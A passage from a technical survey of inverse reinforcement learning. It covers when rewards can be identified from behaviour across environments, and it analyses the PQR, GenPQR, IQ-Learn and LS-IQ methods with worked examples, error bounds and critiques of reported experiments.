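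Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed when this succeeds for deterministic environments in which the agent can get from any state and action to any other. Given a long enough horizon, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The chessboard grid does not meet this condition, because an agent that moves at every step can return to a square only after an even number of steps.

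One state where the agent can stay is enough to break the pattern. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to design a maze where the mouse can stay still. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions, provided that each state has at least as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states. Both results require a reward that does not change over time and a known value for each state at the deadline.

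### Predicting behaviour without the full reward

Some environments contain a variable that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. If the agent earned an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day whatever it did, its choices would be the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable, observing the agent in any number of environments cannot determine the reward up to a constant. The undetermined part does not affect the agent's choices as long as the agent still can't influence the variable.

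They therefore ask when every reward that fits two observed environments also produces the right behaviour in a third. This happens exactly when observing the agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward further. They tested the idea on a grid where wind pushes the agent, with each expert facing a different mix of wind directions. Each additional expert narrowed down the reward until there were four, and further experts did not narrow it more. The reward learned from those four was still not the true one, but it produced the right policy under a new mix of winds.

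The same was true in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Observing the firm at two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to recover the reward, but this was enough to predict its investment at a much higher volatility. Recovering the reward required the extra assumption that it was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment.

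### Environments that barely differ

The rank condition is either true or false, but estimates from data get worse gradually as two environments become more alike. In the two-state example, suppose that in the second environment each button does the opposite of its usual action with probability δ. At δ = 1 the controls are fully swapped, and at δ = 0 the environments are identical. The rank condition holds for every δ above zero. Solving the equations gives

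V(B) − V(A) = (g₁ − g₂)/(1.8δ)

where g₁ and g₂ are the logarithms of the odds that the agent presses "move" in A in the first and second environments. (By symmetry, they are also the log odds of "stay" in B.) Dividing by a small δ magnifies any error in g₁ or g₂.

The third column of the table shows what happens if the observer overestimates the probability of these presses in the second environment by 0.37 percentage points. The last column shows roughly how many choices the observer must record in each environment to estimate V(B) − V(A) with a typical error of 0.1.

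| δ | Agent presses "move" in A | Inferred reward for "move" minus "stay" in A (true value 0) | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.9% | 0.01 | 300 |
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.08 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 70.7% | 0.90 | 3 million |

At δ = 1 per cent, the small error makes the agent's behaviour look the same in both environments. The observer concludes that A and B are equally valuable and that the agent simply likes pressing "move" in A and "stay" in B. This is the same reward, equal to the logarithm of the choice probabilities, that failed when someone swapped the controls.

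In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the observer gets the reward exactly backwards. One of two states pays 1 and the other pays nothing. In the first environment the actions have no effect, and in the second a single action has a very small one. The rank condition holds, but the experts act almost at random, so a reward of −1 for the good state fits them nearly as well as the true reward. They then test this reward in an environment where the agent can stay in the bad state or move permanently to the good one. An agent with the true reward moves 79 per cent of the time at each step, while one trained on the reversed reward moves 4 per cent of the time and loses 4.81 in value. (The published formula for the test environment has the two states the wrong way round, but the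 figure of 4.81 matches this version.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with an angle. The rewards that fit one environment form a flat set, like a line or a plane, and the angle θ measures how differently the sets for the two environments are tilted. Their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In their experiments on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the environments differ more, and the recovered reward became more accurate and transferred better.

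### Choosing where to watch

These results suggest that observers should choose environments carefully. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice matters even with unlimited feedback. In its example, a reward taught in one environment works in both, but a reward taught in the other may fail in the first.

Villin and colleagues tested their method on 100 random mazes. A version that picked the most informative mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the results of cycling through the mazes with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding. If part of the reward doesn't affect behaviour in any of the available environments, no amount of data from them can remove errors about that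 part. The learned reward can still fail in a new environment where that part matters.

### Whether the reward is really shared

The whole approach depends on the agent having the same reward in both environments. Suppose that after the controls are swapped, B pays 2 instead of 1, but the observer assumes that the reward has not changed. The equations still have an exact solution:

| State and action | True reward, original controls | True reward, swapped controls | Inferred reward |
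|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| B, stay | 1 | 2 | 1.05 |
| B, move | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

The inferred reward reproduces the choices in both environments perfectly, but it includes false preferences between buttons. The result would be the same if the reward had stayed at 1 and the temperature α had halved, because choices depend only on the ratio of the reward to α. Villin and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature, and prove that a wrong value adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed temperature.

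More actions make such mistakes easier to detect. The two-state example has four equations for three unknown differences in value, so only one equation is left to check the assumption. With 10 states and five actions, there are 50 equations for 19 unknown differences, and they would usually have no solution if the reward changed between environments. For rewards that change over time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds other assumptions, such as the reward switching as few times as possible.

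The observer and the agent also both have to know how each environment works. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes, as economies do, instead of finding two experts. This works only once the expert has adapted to the change. If the two-state agent hasn't noticed that someone swapped the controls, it presses the same buttons as before. An observer who knows about the swap and assumes that the agent does too will again conclude that the agent simply likes those buttons.

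## Deep PQR: errors in Q and in reward measured side by side

Most experiments in inverse reinforcement learning measure either how well a learned policy performs or how accurate a learned reward is. Geng and colleagues measured errors in both the Q-function and the reward for the same simulated agents, whose rewards they had defined themselves. Their method, PQR, estimates the policy first, then the Q-function, then the reward, and an error at any stage carries over to the next. Because it uses neural networks, PQR can handle states with dozens of continuous variables. It also allows random transitions and rewards that depend on the action.

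### From policy to Q to reward

PQR needs γ, α and an anchor action whose reward g(s) the analyst knows in every state. In the experiments, g(s) is zero.

1. *Policy.* A neural network learns π(a|s) from the recorded choices. Geng and colleagues trained it with AIRL, but they kept only AIRL's policy and discarded its reward. Any other method that predicts choices would do.
2. *Q-function.* A second network learns the anchor's action value from the equation Q(s, anchor) = g(s) + γE[Q(s′, anchor) − α log π(anchor|s′)], where s′ follows the anchor action. This is the equation that Kang uses to prove that an anchor identifies the reward. The bracket equals V(s′), so no other action's value appears, and the task is like planning for an agent with only one available action. The network starts from a guess, computes the right-hand side for every recorded use of the anchor, learns to predict the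 results, and repeats. The softmax rule then gives the other action values: Q(s,a) = Q(s, anchor) + α log(π(a|s)/π(anchor|s)).
3. *Reward.* A third network learns to predict V(s′) from the current state and action, using the recorded next states for all actions. Subtracting γ times this prediction from Q(s,a) gives the reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 1, and the second network estimates the anchor action's value as 14 in some state. The expert takes the anchor action there 10 per cent of the time and another action 40 per cent of the time. The other action is four times as likely, so its value is 14 + log 4 = 15.4. If the third network predicts a next-state value of 16, the other action's reward is 15.4 − 0.9 × 16 = 1.0. If it predicts 16.5, 3 per cent more, the reward falls to about 0.5.

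Geng and colleagues prove that PQR recovers both functions exactly if the policy and the averages over next states are exact. In practice, they suggest setting a minimum probability, because the logarithms of very small estimated probabilities are extremely large negative numbers.

### The simulated agents

The state is a list of 5, 10, 20 or 40 numbers. With p numbers in the list, each lies between −p and p. There are five actions, numbered 0 to 4, and action 0 is the anchor. The reward is

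r(s,a) = a tanh(x) / (4W)

where x is a weighted sum of the state (divided by p) and the action (divided by 4), and W is the sum of the weights. The function tanh squashes x into the range from −1 to 1, so the reward is not linear in the state. Action 0 always earns zero.

Each action adds the same amount to every number in the state, ranging from −0.5 for action 0 to +0.3 for action 4. If this would take any number out of range, the agent jumps to a random state instead. Most steps are small and predictable, but jumps are not rare. An agent that starts in a random state and keeps choosing action 0 reaches the edge after about four steps on average.

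Geng and colleagues trained an expert for each state size using soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method for softmax agents, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. They ran each expert for 50,000 steps, then gave the inverse methods the resulting records and the correct γ and α.

The formula gives the true reward exactly, but a continuous problem with 40 dimensions has no formula for Q. The "true" action values presumably come from the expert's network, whose final training loss was 0.004 with five dimensions and 0.012 with 40. Errors in that network directly affect the comparison of Q-functions. They also affect the comparison of rewards, because the expert's choices then fit a slightly different reward from the one in the formula.

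### What the plots allow us to compare

Geng and colleagues report mean squared errors (the average squared difference between estimated and true values) in plots, without a table of figures. The Q plots show error during training for PQR and for MaxEnt-IRL, Ziebart's maximum-entropy method from 2008. The five-dimensional plot covers about 60 iterations on a scale that runs to about 2, while the other three cover about 200 iterations on a scale that runs to about 20. PQR starts out less accurate than MaxEnt-IRL because its Q estimate is the sum of three network outputs that are all inaccurate early in training. After enough iterations, it becomes much more accurate than MaxEnt-IRL.

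The plots of reward error show only final results for four methods and cut off every error above 9. PQR has the lowest error and MaxEnt-IRL the highest, and errors grow with the number of dimensions. Geng and colleagues conclude that PQR estimates both functions accurately. They do not say which of its two errors is larger, and the different scales make this hard to judge from the plots.

Even exact figures would need careful interpretation, because action values are usually much larger than rewards. With five actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a softmax agent whose rewards were all zero would still have action values of 14.5, so a typical error of 1 in Q would be only about 7 per cent. The size of the rewards depends on the weights, which Geng and colleagues do not specify. If all the weights are positive, no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a mean squared error of 1 would be worse than guessing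 zero everywhere.

The ratio between the two errors also depends on how the errors in Q are arranged. Suppose the policy estimate is exact, so that the only mistakes are in the level of Q in each state, and suppose these mistakes are all the same size. At γ = 0.9, the mean squared error in the reward is then:

- 0.01 times the error in Q, if the current and next states have the same mistake;
- 1.81 times the error in Q, if the two mistakes are unrelated;
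- 3.61 times the error in Q, if they have opposite signs.

A smoothly varying network tends to make similar mistakes in nearby states, and most steps in this environment lead to a nearby state. The reward error could therefore be smaller than the Q error in absolute terms, but larger relative to the true rewards than the Q error is relative to the true Q-values.

### Help for the other methods

The rival methods were not designed for this problem, so Geng and colleagues gave two of them true values that PQR did not receive. For MaxEnt-IRL, they supplied the true value of action 0 in the state whose entries are all zero, and shifted the method's whole Q-function by a constant to match it. This improved its results significantly, but a single constant cannot correct a Q-function whose level is wrong by different amounts in different states.

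SPL-GD, published by Stefano Ermon and colleagues in 2015, assumes that the reward is linear and works only with a finite number of states. To adapt it, Geng and colleagues used the true Q and V to compute Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each recorded step, then fitted a linear regression to the results. These values equal the true rewards except when the agent jumps to a random state. The regression therefore had very little to infer, and its errors mainly show that a linear function fits this reward badly.

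The fourth method, D-AIRL, is the state-only version of AIRL. It received no true values, and its assumptions do not hold here because the reward depends on the action and some transitions are random.

Only PQR uses the fact that action 0 earns nothing. To make the reward comparison fairer, Geng and colleagues subtracted each rival's own estimate for action 0 from its estimates for the other actions. The formulas show how much this changes the comparison:

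| Method | True values it received | What remains after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-IRL | One action value | The gap in Q between each action and action 0 |
| SPL-GD | Q and V at every recorded step | A constant times the action number, the same in every state |
| D-AIRL | None | Zero for every action |

The entry for SPL-GD is based on the assumption that the regression has no terms that multiply the state by the action. The entry for D-AIRL follows because a state-only reward is the same for every action. Geng and colleagues do not comment on this consequence.

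The subtraction cancels the constant shift, so MaxEnt-IRL's true action value makes no difference. The method is left with only the differences in Q between actions, which can be inferred from choices, and it did worst of the four methods. If D-AIRL's estimates really were zero everywhere, then guessing zero came closer to the true rewards than MaxEnt-IRL's estimated differences in Q did.

### The same environment with fewer anchor observations

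*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives exact figures for PQR's reward error in the same synthetic environment, averaged over 100 runs. It compares PQR with a newer method, GenPQR, using the same AIRL policy estimate for both, so any difference in accuracy arises after the policy step.

| Recorded trajectories | Uses of the anchor | PQR error | PQR correlation | GenPQR error | GenPQR correlation |
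|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The errors are again mean squared errors in the reward. The correlations between estimated and true rewards are easier to interpret because they don't depend on scale. A correlation of 0.46 means that, even after the best possible rescaling, PQR's estimates account for only about a fifth of the variation in the true rewards, while a correlation of 0.73 means they account for about half.

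GenPQR starts with log π(a|s), which is a reward that fits the choices. It estimates how much of this reward an agent would collect by taking action a once and the anchor action at every later step, then subtracts what the agent would collect by taking the anchor at every step. This gives the reward that fits the same choices and is zero for the anchor. GenPQR's regression learns from every step, while PQR learns the anchor's value only from steps on which the expert took the anchor. GenPQR also doesn't need the separate network for next-state values.

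With 200 trajectories, PQR's reward error is nearly three times GenPQR's, even though both methods have the same information about the gaps in Q. The difference grows with the number of actions. With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduces the number of times the anchor is used from about 6,400 to 800. PQR's error rises above 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5.

Another experiment replaces the anchor with outside data on average rewards. The environment has 20 actions, and a second dataset records states and noisy rewards but not actions. GenPQR uses this dataset to fix the average reward in each state. With 5,000 extra trajectories, its error is 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it uses the anchor and 2.25 for PQR. With only 100 extra trajectories, the additional data make no clear difference.

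These experiments measure only the reward, so they do not show whether PQR's action values were any better.

### How an error in the policy spreads

Geng and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the average errors in Q and in the reward. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated log π(a|s). At γ = 0.9, it can spread as follows:

1. *State values.* The anchor equation adds up the errors in the anchor's log probability over an endless run of anchor actions. V can therefore be wrong by αε(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10αε.
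2. *Action values.* Since Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s), the action's own log probability adds another αε, for a total of 11αε.
3. *Rewards.* Subtracting 0.9 times the next state's value can add 9αε, for a total of 20αε.

The last figure matches the term 2αε/(1 − γ) in Geng and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem's term for Q is γαε/(1 − γ), or 9αε. That term covers the error in the anchor's own value but not the step from the anchor to the other actions, which can add as much as 2αε. The appendix includes this 2αε in its lemmas and early in the proof but omits it from the final line. Restoring it makes the reward bound 1.8 times the Q bound instead of 2.2 times.

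The error in the reward can be smaller than the error in Q, even though its bound is larger. Suppose the estimated log probability of the anchor is too low by ε in every state, and that of some other action is too high by ε. Then V is too high by 10αε everywhere, and Q for that other action is too high by 11αε. The reward is too high by 11αε − 9αε = 2αε. With α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error is 1.1 in Q and 0.2 in the reward. The reward error reaches 20αε only if V is too high by 10αε in the current state and too low by 10αε in the next one.

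The bounds also include errors from training the networks. At γ = 0.9, the error in fitting the anchor's value is multiplied by 10C in the Q bound and by 19C in the reward bound, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. The reward bound has a further term for the third network. Both bounds also have a term for the error that remains if training stops after N rounds. In the printed theorem, this term is smaller for the reward (1.9C × 0.9ᴺ) than for Q (20C × 0.9ᴺ), but in the proof it is larger for the reward (38R × 0.9ᴺ) than for Q (20R × 0.9ᴺ), where R is the size of the largest reward.

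An upper bound of this kind shows that PQR's errors become small if the policy estimate is accurate, the networks fit well and training lasts long enough, but we can't use it to tell how large the errors were in the simulations, or whether the error in Q or in the reward was larger.

The bound for GenPQR uses average errors in the log policy instead of the largest error. It also includes an explicit factor for the effect of rare anchors, equal to one over the square root of the anchor's smallest probability in any state. If that probability falls from 25 to 4 per cent, the factor rises from 2 to 5.

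### Wrong assumptions about the agent

In the main experiments, PQR had the correct γ and α and a genuine anchor. Geng and colleagues then tested what happens when each of these is wrong, with 10-dimensional states.

To test sensitivity to the discount factor, Geng and colleagues trained experts with γ = 0, 0.5 and 0.9, while PQR always assumed 0.9. MaxEnt-IRL, which in effect assumes γ = 0, was very accurate for the expert with γ = 0. PQR did worse there because it subtracted future values that this expert had ignored. As the expert's γ rose, PQR's error fell and MaxEnt-IRL's grew, until at 0.9 PQR's was low and MaxEnt-IRL's was very large. Even at its worst, PQR's error was smaller than MaxEnt-IRL's at its worst, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the anchor keeping the estimated reward at roughly the right scale. They did not test PQR with a γ lower than the expert's.

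To test the effect of a wrong temperature, Geng and colleagues trained experts with α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, while PQR always assumed α = 1. The error was much larger when the true α was 0.1. They prove that when the anchor action has zero reward, the estimated reward is proportional to the assumed α. If the true α is 0.5, assuming 1 doubles every reward, which gives the same mean squared error as guessing zero. If the true α is 0.1, every estimate is ten times too large, and the mean squared error is 81 times that of guessing zero. An expert with α = 0.1 also takes poor actions very rarely, which makes the probabilities of those actions harder to estimate.

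The estimated action values are also proportional to the temperature α, so a wrong α causes the same percentage error in Q as in the reward. It does not change the sign or order of the rewards. To find the right α, an analyst needs an outside figure, such as the engine price in Rust's study. If PQR with α = 1 gives an average reward of 0.8 and the analyst knows that the expert received 0.2 on average, then α should be 0.25.

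In the anchor experiment, Geng and colleagues changed the true reward to one they describe as depending only on the state. (The printed formula still includes the action, probably by mistake.) PQR treated a randomly chosen action as an anchor with zero reward. They warn that PQR's performance may not be guaranteed in such cases. D-AIRL, which assumes a state-only reward, was the most accurate method. A state-only reward gives every action the same amount as the anchor, so it can satisfy both methods' assumptions only if it is zero everywhere. The results of the two experiments therefore depend heavily on which assumption the researchers built into the true reward.

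### Predicting which routes airlines enter

Geng and colleagues also applied PQR to the decisions of 11 American airlines about which markets to enter, where a market is a pair of cities. With 60 metropolitan areas, there are 1,770 pairs. The state includes the distance between the cities, their populations, the number of passengers, the number of competitors with non-stop flights, and whether the airline already serves the market. Staying out is the anchor, with a reward of zero. They set γ to 0.95 and α to 1, trained the method on data from 2013 and 2014, and tested its predictions on January 2015. (These dates are puzzling, because TWA, America West, Northwest and Continental are among the 11 airlines and had all disappeared in mergers by then.)

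PQR predicted the airlines' decisions better than SPL-GD did, but this could be expected because PQR is more flexible and SPL-GD is limited to linear rewards. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out that the optimal policy is the same whatever anchor and anchor reward the analyst assumes, so the comparison also cannot test the assumption that staying out earns nothing. Suppose an airline that stays out of a market can use the aircraft elsewhere and earn 0.5. The true reward for entering is then 0.5 higher than PQR's estimate in every state, so a market with an estimated reward of −0.3 has a true reward of 0.2.

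The estimates have some indirect support. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involve Dallas, its largest hub, and earlier economic research found that hubs reduce the cost of serving connecting markets. However, an airline also enters markets around its hub more often, so a method that merely reproduced its choices could give a similar ranking.

Geng and colleagues used the estimated rewards to predict how airlines would respond if the number of non-stop competitors in every market rose from five to nine. The predicted probability of entry fell for most airlines, especially the smaller ones, but rose for American. They suspect that something missing from the data affects both the number of competitors and American's decisions. Strong demand, for example, could attract American and its rivals to the same markets, and American's estimated reward for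 entering would then wrongly increase with the number of rivals.

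## IQ-Learn: learning Q first and computing the reward from it

Unlike PQR, *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need an anchor action to estimate the Q-function. It searches directly for a Q-function, then uses it to compute both the policy and the reward. Garg and colleagues designed it mainly for imitation, but also proposed it as a way to recover rewards.

### One reward for each Q-function

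Adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL train a classifier and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. Garg and colleagues avoided this contest by training a single model of Q. With α = 1, the policy is the softmax of Q, and the reward is

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

For fixed P and γ, each Q gives one reward through this formula, and each reward has one Q because its Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. The same is true if we fix any policy and compute V from it, as IQ-Learn does when actions are continuous. We can therefore cover every possible reward by searching over Q, without solving a planning problem for each candidate, which is also how ValueWalk saves time.

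### The objective and the algorithm

IQ-Learn looks for the Q-function that maximises

J(Q) = E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − λE[r_Q(s,a)²]

The first and last averages are over the expert's steps, with later steps discounted, and the middle one is over starting states s₀.

- *The expert's reward.* The first term is the average reward per step that the expert would earn if r_Q were the true reward.
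- *The ideal agent's score.* V(s₀) is what an ideal softmax agent would collect from the start, including entropy bonuses. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this total into an average per step. Finding it for a given reward normally takes planning, but here it comes straight from Q.
- *The penalty.* The last term keeps the rewards from becoming very large, and λ sets its strength.

The first two terms favour rewards under which the expert does almost as well as the ideal agent. Because the values cancel along a path, (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] equals the expert's average of V(s) − γV(s′). Subtracting this from the first term leaves the expert's average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is log π(a|s). As Kang points out, maximising the first two terms therefore matches the softmax of Q to the expert's policy. This is behavioural cloning, so the transition probabilities affect the choice of Q only through the penalty.

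Training repeats the first three steps below:

1. Draw a batch of the expert's steps and, if the learner can practise in the environment, an equal number of the learner's own. Compute Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each step.
2. Adjust Q to increase the objective.
3. Update the policy. With a few discrete actions, the new policy is simply the softmax of Q. With continuous actions, a second network learns to approximate it.
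4. After training, compute the reward of any observed transition as Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Averaging over next states gives r(s,a).

Garg and colleagues added this to existing reinforcement learning programs with fewer than 15 extra lines of code. However, when transitions are random, using one observed next state in place of the average and squaring the result adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the penalty, by the same calculation that Kang gives for squared Bellman errors. The extra term favours Q-functions that assign similar values to all the states an action might lead to, whether or not those states are equally good.

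### Why the reward is still ambiguous

The reward is harder to recover than Q even though each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. The expert's choices don't determine the level of Q in each state, so they fit infinitely many Q-functions, each with its own reward. Any of these Q-functions is enough to imitate the expert, but recovering the expert's reward requires finding the right one.

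Kang shows that the first two terms of the objective cannot distinguish between Q-functions that differ only by an arbitrary amount c(s) added to every action value in each state. Adding c(s) raises the first term by (1 − γ)E[c(s₀)], but the second term lowers the total by the same amount, so only the penalty changes. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective has a single best Q-function, but the penalty makes it unique. Kang calls the result "a penalty preference rather than statistical identification".

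We can work out this preference for the two-state example. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in A or B, and λ is so small that IQ-Learn reproduces the agent's choices almost exactly. The penalty then picks the Q-function whose rewards have the smallest average square:

| State and action | True Q | True reward | Q chosen by the penalty | Reward chosen by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
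| A, stay | 11.2 | 0 | 4.6 | −0.66 |
| A, move | 12.1 | 0 | 5.5 | −0.16 |
| B, stay | 13.1 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.28 |
| B, move | 12.2 | 1 | 5.0 | −0.22 |

The gap of 0.9 between the action values in each state is correct, but the rewards are wrong by different amounts. They include a preference the agent does not have, for moving in A and staying in B. If someone swapped the controls, an agent that always took the best action under these rewards would press "move" in A and remain there, earning nothing.

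Garg and colleagues derive a formula that explains where such rewards come from. At the optimum,

r(s,a) = (1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)) / (2λ)

where ρ and ρ_E are the discounted frequencies with which the learner and the expert take action a in state s. The reward is positive where the learner does something less often than the expert, and negative where it does it more often. If the two matched perfectly, every reward would be zero, but a softmax agent with zero reward would choose at random. The learner therefore always falls slightly short of a perfect match.

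The reward formula depends on the penalty. With λ = 1/4, a step that the learner takes twice as often as the expert has a reward of −2. Under a penalty based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, the same step has a reward of −0.29. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Garg and colleagues found that the two penalties produced similar scores, so good imitation is no reason to prefer one reward over the other.

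### Imitation scores

IQ-Learn imitates very well from little data. The table gives scores on simulated robots after training on one demonstration. ValueDICE is an earlier method that also learns a Q-function, but with adversarial training.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
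| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The difference between IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning is greatest on Humanoid, the most complex of the five robots. Even with ten demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored only 2,057, compared with IQ-Learn's 5,288. On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 19 on Pong (expert: 21) and 320 on Breakout (expert: 376), but only 3,025 on BeamRider (expert: 4,295).

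Practising in the environment helps the learner handle states missing from the demonstrations. Garg and colleagues built a small example in which an action leads half the time to a state that the single demonstration doesn't include. The right move there returns the agent to a state that the demonstration does include. Behavioural cloning never learned this move and scored 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn scored 100.

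### What the reward correlations measure

To test the recovered rewards, Garg and colleagues correlated them with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 on both Hopper and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Half-Cheetah and Pong, the learner performed almost as well as the expert even though its rewards matched the true ones less closely.

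For Hopper, IQ-Learn reports comparing the recovered and true total rewards of whole episodes. It must have done the same for CartPole, where the true reward is 1 at every step, because correlation with a constant is undefined. The true total for a CartPole episode is the number of steps the pole stayed up, so the totals from any constant positive reward would have had a correlation of 1 with the true totals.

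The total reward for an episode can be right even when the rewards at individual steps are badly wrong. Suppose the true reward is 3 at every step, but the recovered reward alternates between 13 and −7. Every step is wrong by 10, but the total is right for any even number of steps, so the recovered and true totals correlate perfectly across episodes of different even lengths. Potential shaping causes errors of this kind when γ is close to 1, because most of the potential added at one step is subtracted at another. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the recovered rewards have the right scale.

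The results for other methods suggest that the test is lenient. On Hopper, GAIL's correlation was 0.90, although GAIL is not designed to recover a reward. SQIL, which gives the learner a reward of 1 for every expert step and 0 for every step of its own, reached 0.72.

Garg and colleagues also mapped the recovered rewards in grid worlds but gave no error figures. One map closely resembled the one from Ziebart's maximum-entropy method, and IQ-Learn produced it more than three times as fast. The resemblance is limited evidence that the rewards were right, because Ziebart's method also has to choose one of many rewards that fit the observed behaviour. In a point maze, a version of IQ-Learn restricted to state-only rewards gave high rewards on every side of the target, so the rewards did not depend on the direction of approach. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards generally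 depend on the transition probabilities, so they can't simply be transferred to a new environment.

### Bellman errors that cancel out

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* makes a related criticism of IQ-Learn and other methods that match how often the expert takes each action in each state. A Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for a given state and action. The appendix proves that perfect matching makes these errors average zero over the expert's steps, but does not make each one zero. For example, the errors could be +1 on half the steps and −1 on the other half. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain conclude that computing the reward from such a Q-function is not justified.

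The criticism applies only to the Bellman equation for the true reward. IQ-Learn's Q always satisfies the equation for the recovered reward, r_Q, because the method defines r_Q as the reward that makes the equation hold. If we use the true reward instead, the Bellman error at each state and action is the true reward minus r_Q. In the two-state example, this error is smallest for moving from A (0.16) and largest for moving from B (1.22).

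These errors do not matter for imitation. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain propose a method whose loss has two parts. One measures how well Q predicts the observed choices, and the other is the squared Bellman error of an anchor action with a known reward. Imitation needs only the first part, so they call it strictly easier than recovering the reward. They also measure IQ-Learn's reward errors on simulated bus-engine data.

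### LS-IQ and later methods

In theory, IQ-Learn penalises rewards only on the expert's steps. This proved unstable with continuous actions, so Garg and colleagues' program also penalised rewards on the learner's steps. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. With equal weight on both kinds of step and a penalty constant c, the best reward becomes

r(s,a) = (1/c) × (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ)

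which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Under the original penalty, a step that the learner takes ten times as often as the expert has a reward of −4.5/λ, and the figure has no lower limit as the ratio grows. Under the new one, its reward is −0.82/c.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also show that the objective amounts to pulling r_Q towards 1/c on the expert's steps and towards −1/c on the learner's. The constant c therefore sets the scale of both the reward and Q, regardless of the scale of the expert's true reward.

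Their method, LS-IQ, makes two further changes:

- *Endings.* IQ-Learn gives a finished episode a value of zero. If the learner's steps have negative rewards, ending the episode early can then look attractive. LS-IQ treats the final state as one that goes on paying −1/c for ever when the learner reaches it, or 1/c when the expert does. At c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a learner's fall is therefore worth −100 instead of 0. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, IQ-Learn failed to reach the goal consistently, while an agent with the corrected values succeeded.
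- *Fixed targets.* On the expert's steps, LS-IQ pulls Q towards the largest possible value, which is also 100 in this example. This made training much more stable, although Al-Hafez and colleagues justify it only intuitively.

The fixed target makes LS-IQ less suitable for recovering rewards. If Q reached 100 on every expert step, the computed reward would always be 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. A step towards a goal would earn as much as reaching it, whatever the expert valued. Al-Hafez and colleagues measured how well LS-IQ imitates, but not the errors in its reward. On six simulated walking and running tasks, it imitated as well as or better than IQ-Learn, GAIL and SQIL.

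IQ-Learn has several other successors. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) extends it to teams of agents, and *RIZE* (2025) keeps the formula for the reward but makes the penalty adaptive. Researchers have also applied the formula to language models. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), on arranging the components of computer chips, still uses IQ-Learn as its representative method for learning a reward from expert examples.

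The diffusion-based method of Chen and colleagues separates the stages that IQ-Learn combines. When fitting Q, it also requires the expert's action to have a Q-value higher than those of slightly altered actions by a small margin. A second network then learns V by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q − V)/α. The minimum occurs where exp(z) averages 1, which is how V is defined when there are too many actions to sum. The margin only compares actions within a state, so it does not help set the level of Q.

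## Accurate imitation with inaccurate rewards: the simulated bus experiments

Nobody knows Harold Zurcher's true reward, so we can't use Rust's records to measure how far an estimate is from it. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* avoids this problem by simulating buses and a manager whose reward the researchers chose. It reports the reward errors of IQ-Learn, behavioural cloning and a new method, GLADIUS. Like PQR, GLADIUS uses an anchor action, but it doesn't estimate the policy in a separate first stage.

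### Fitting the choices and the anchor together

GLADIUS trains a neural network for Q, with α = 1, on the sum of two losses:

- *Choices.* The first loss is the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded steps, where π is the softmax of Q. Minimising it makes Q predict the agent's choices as well as possible, which determines the gaps between action values in each state.
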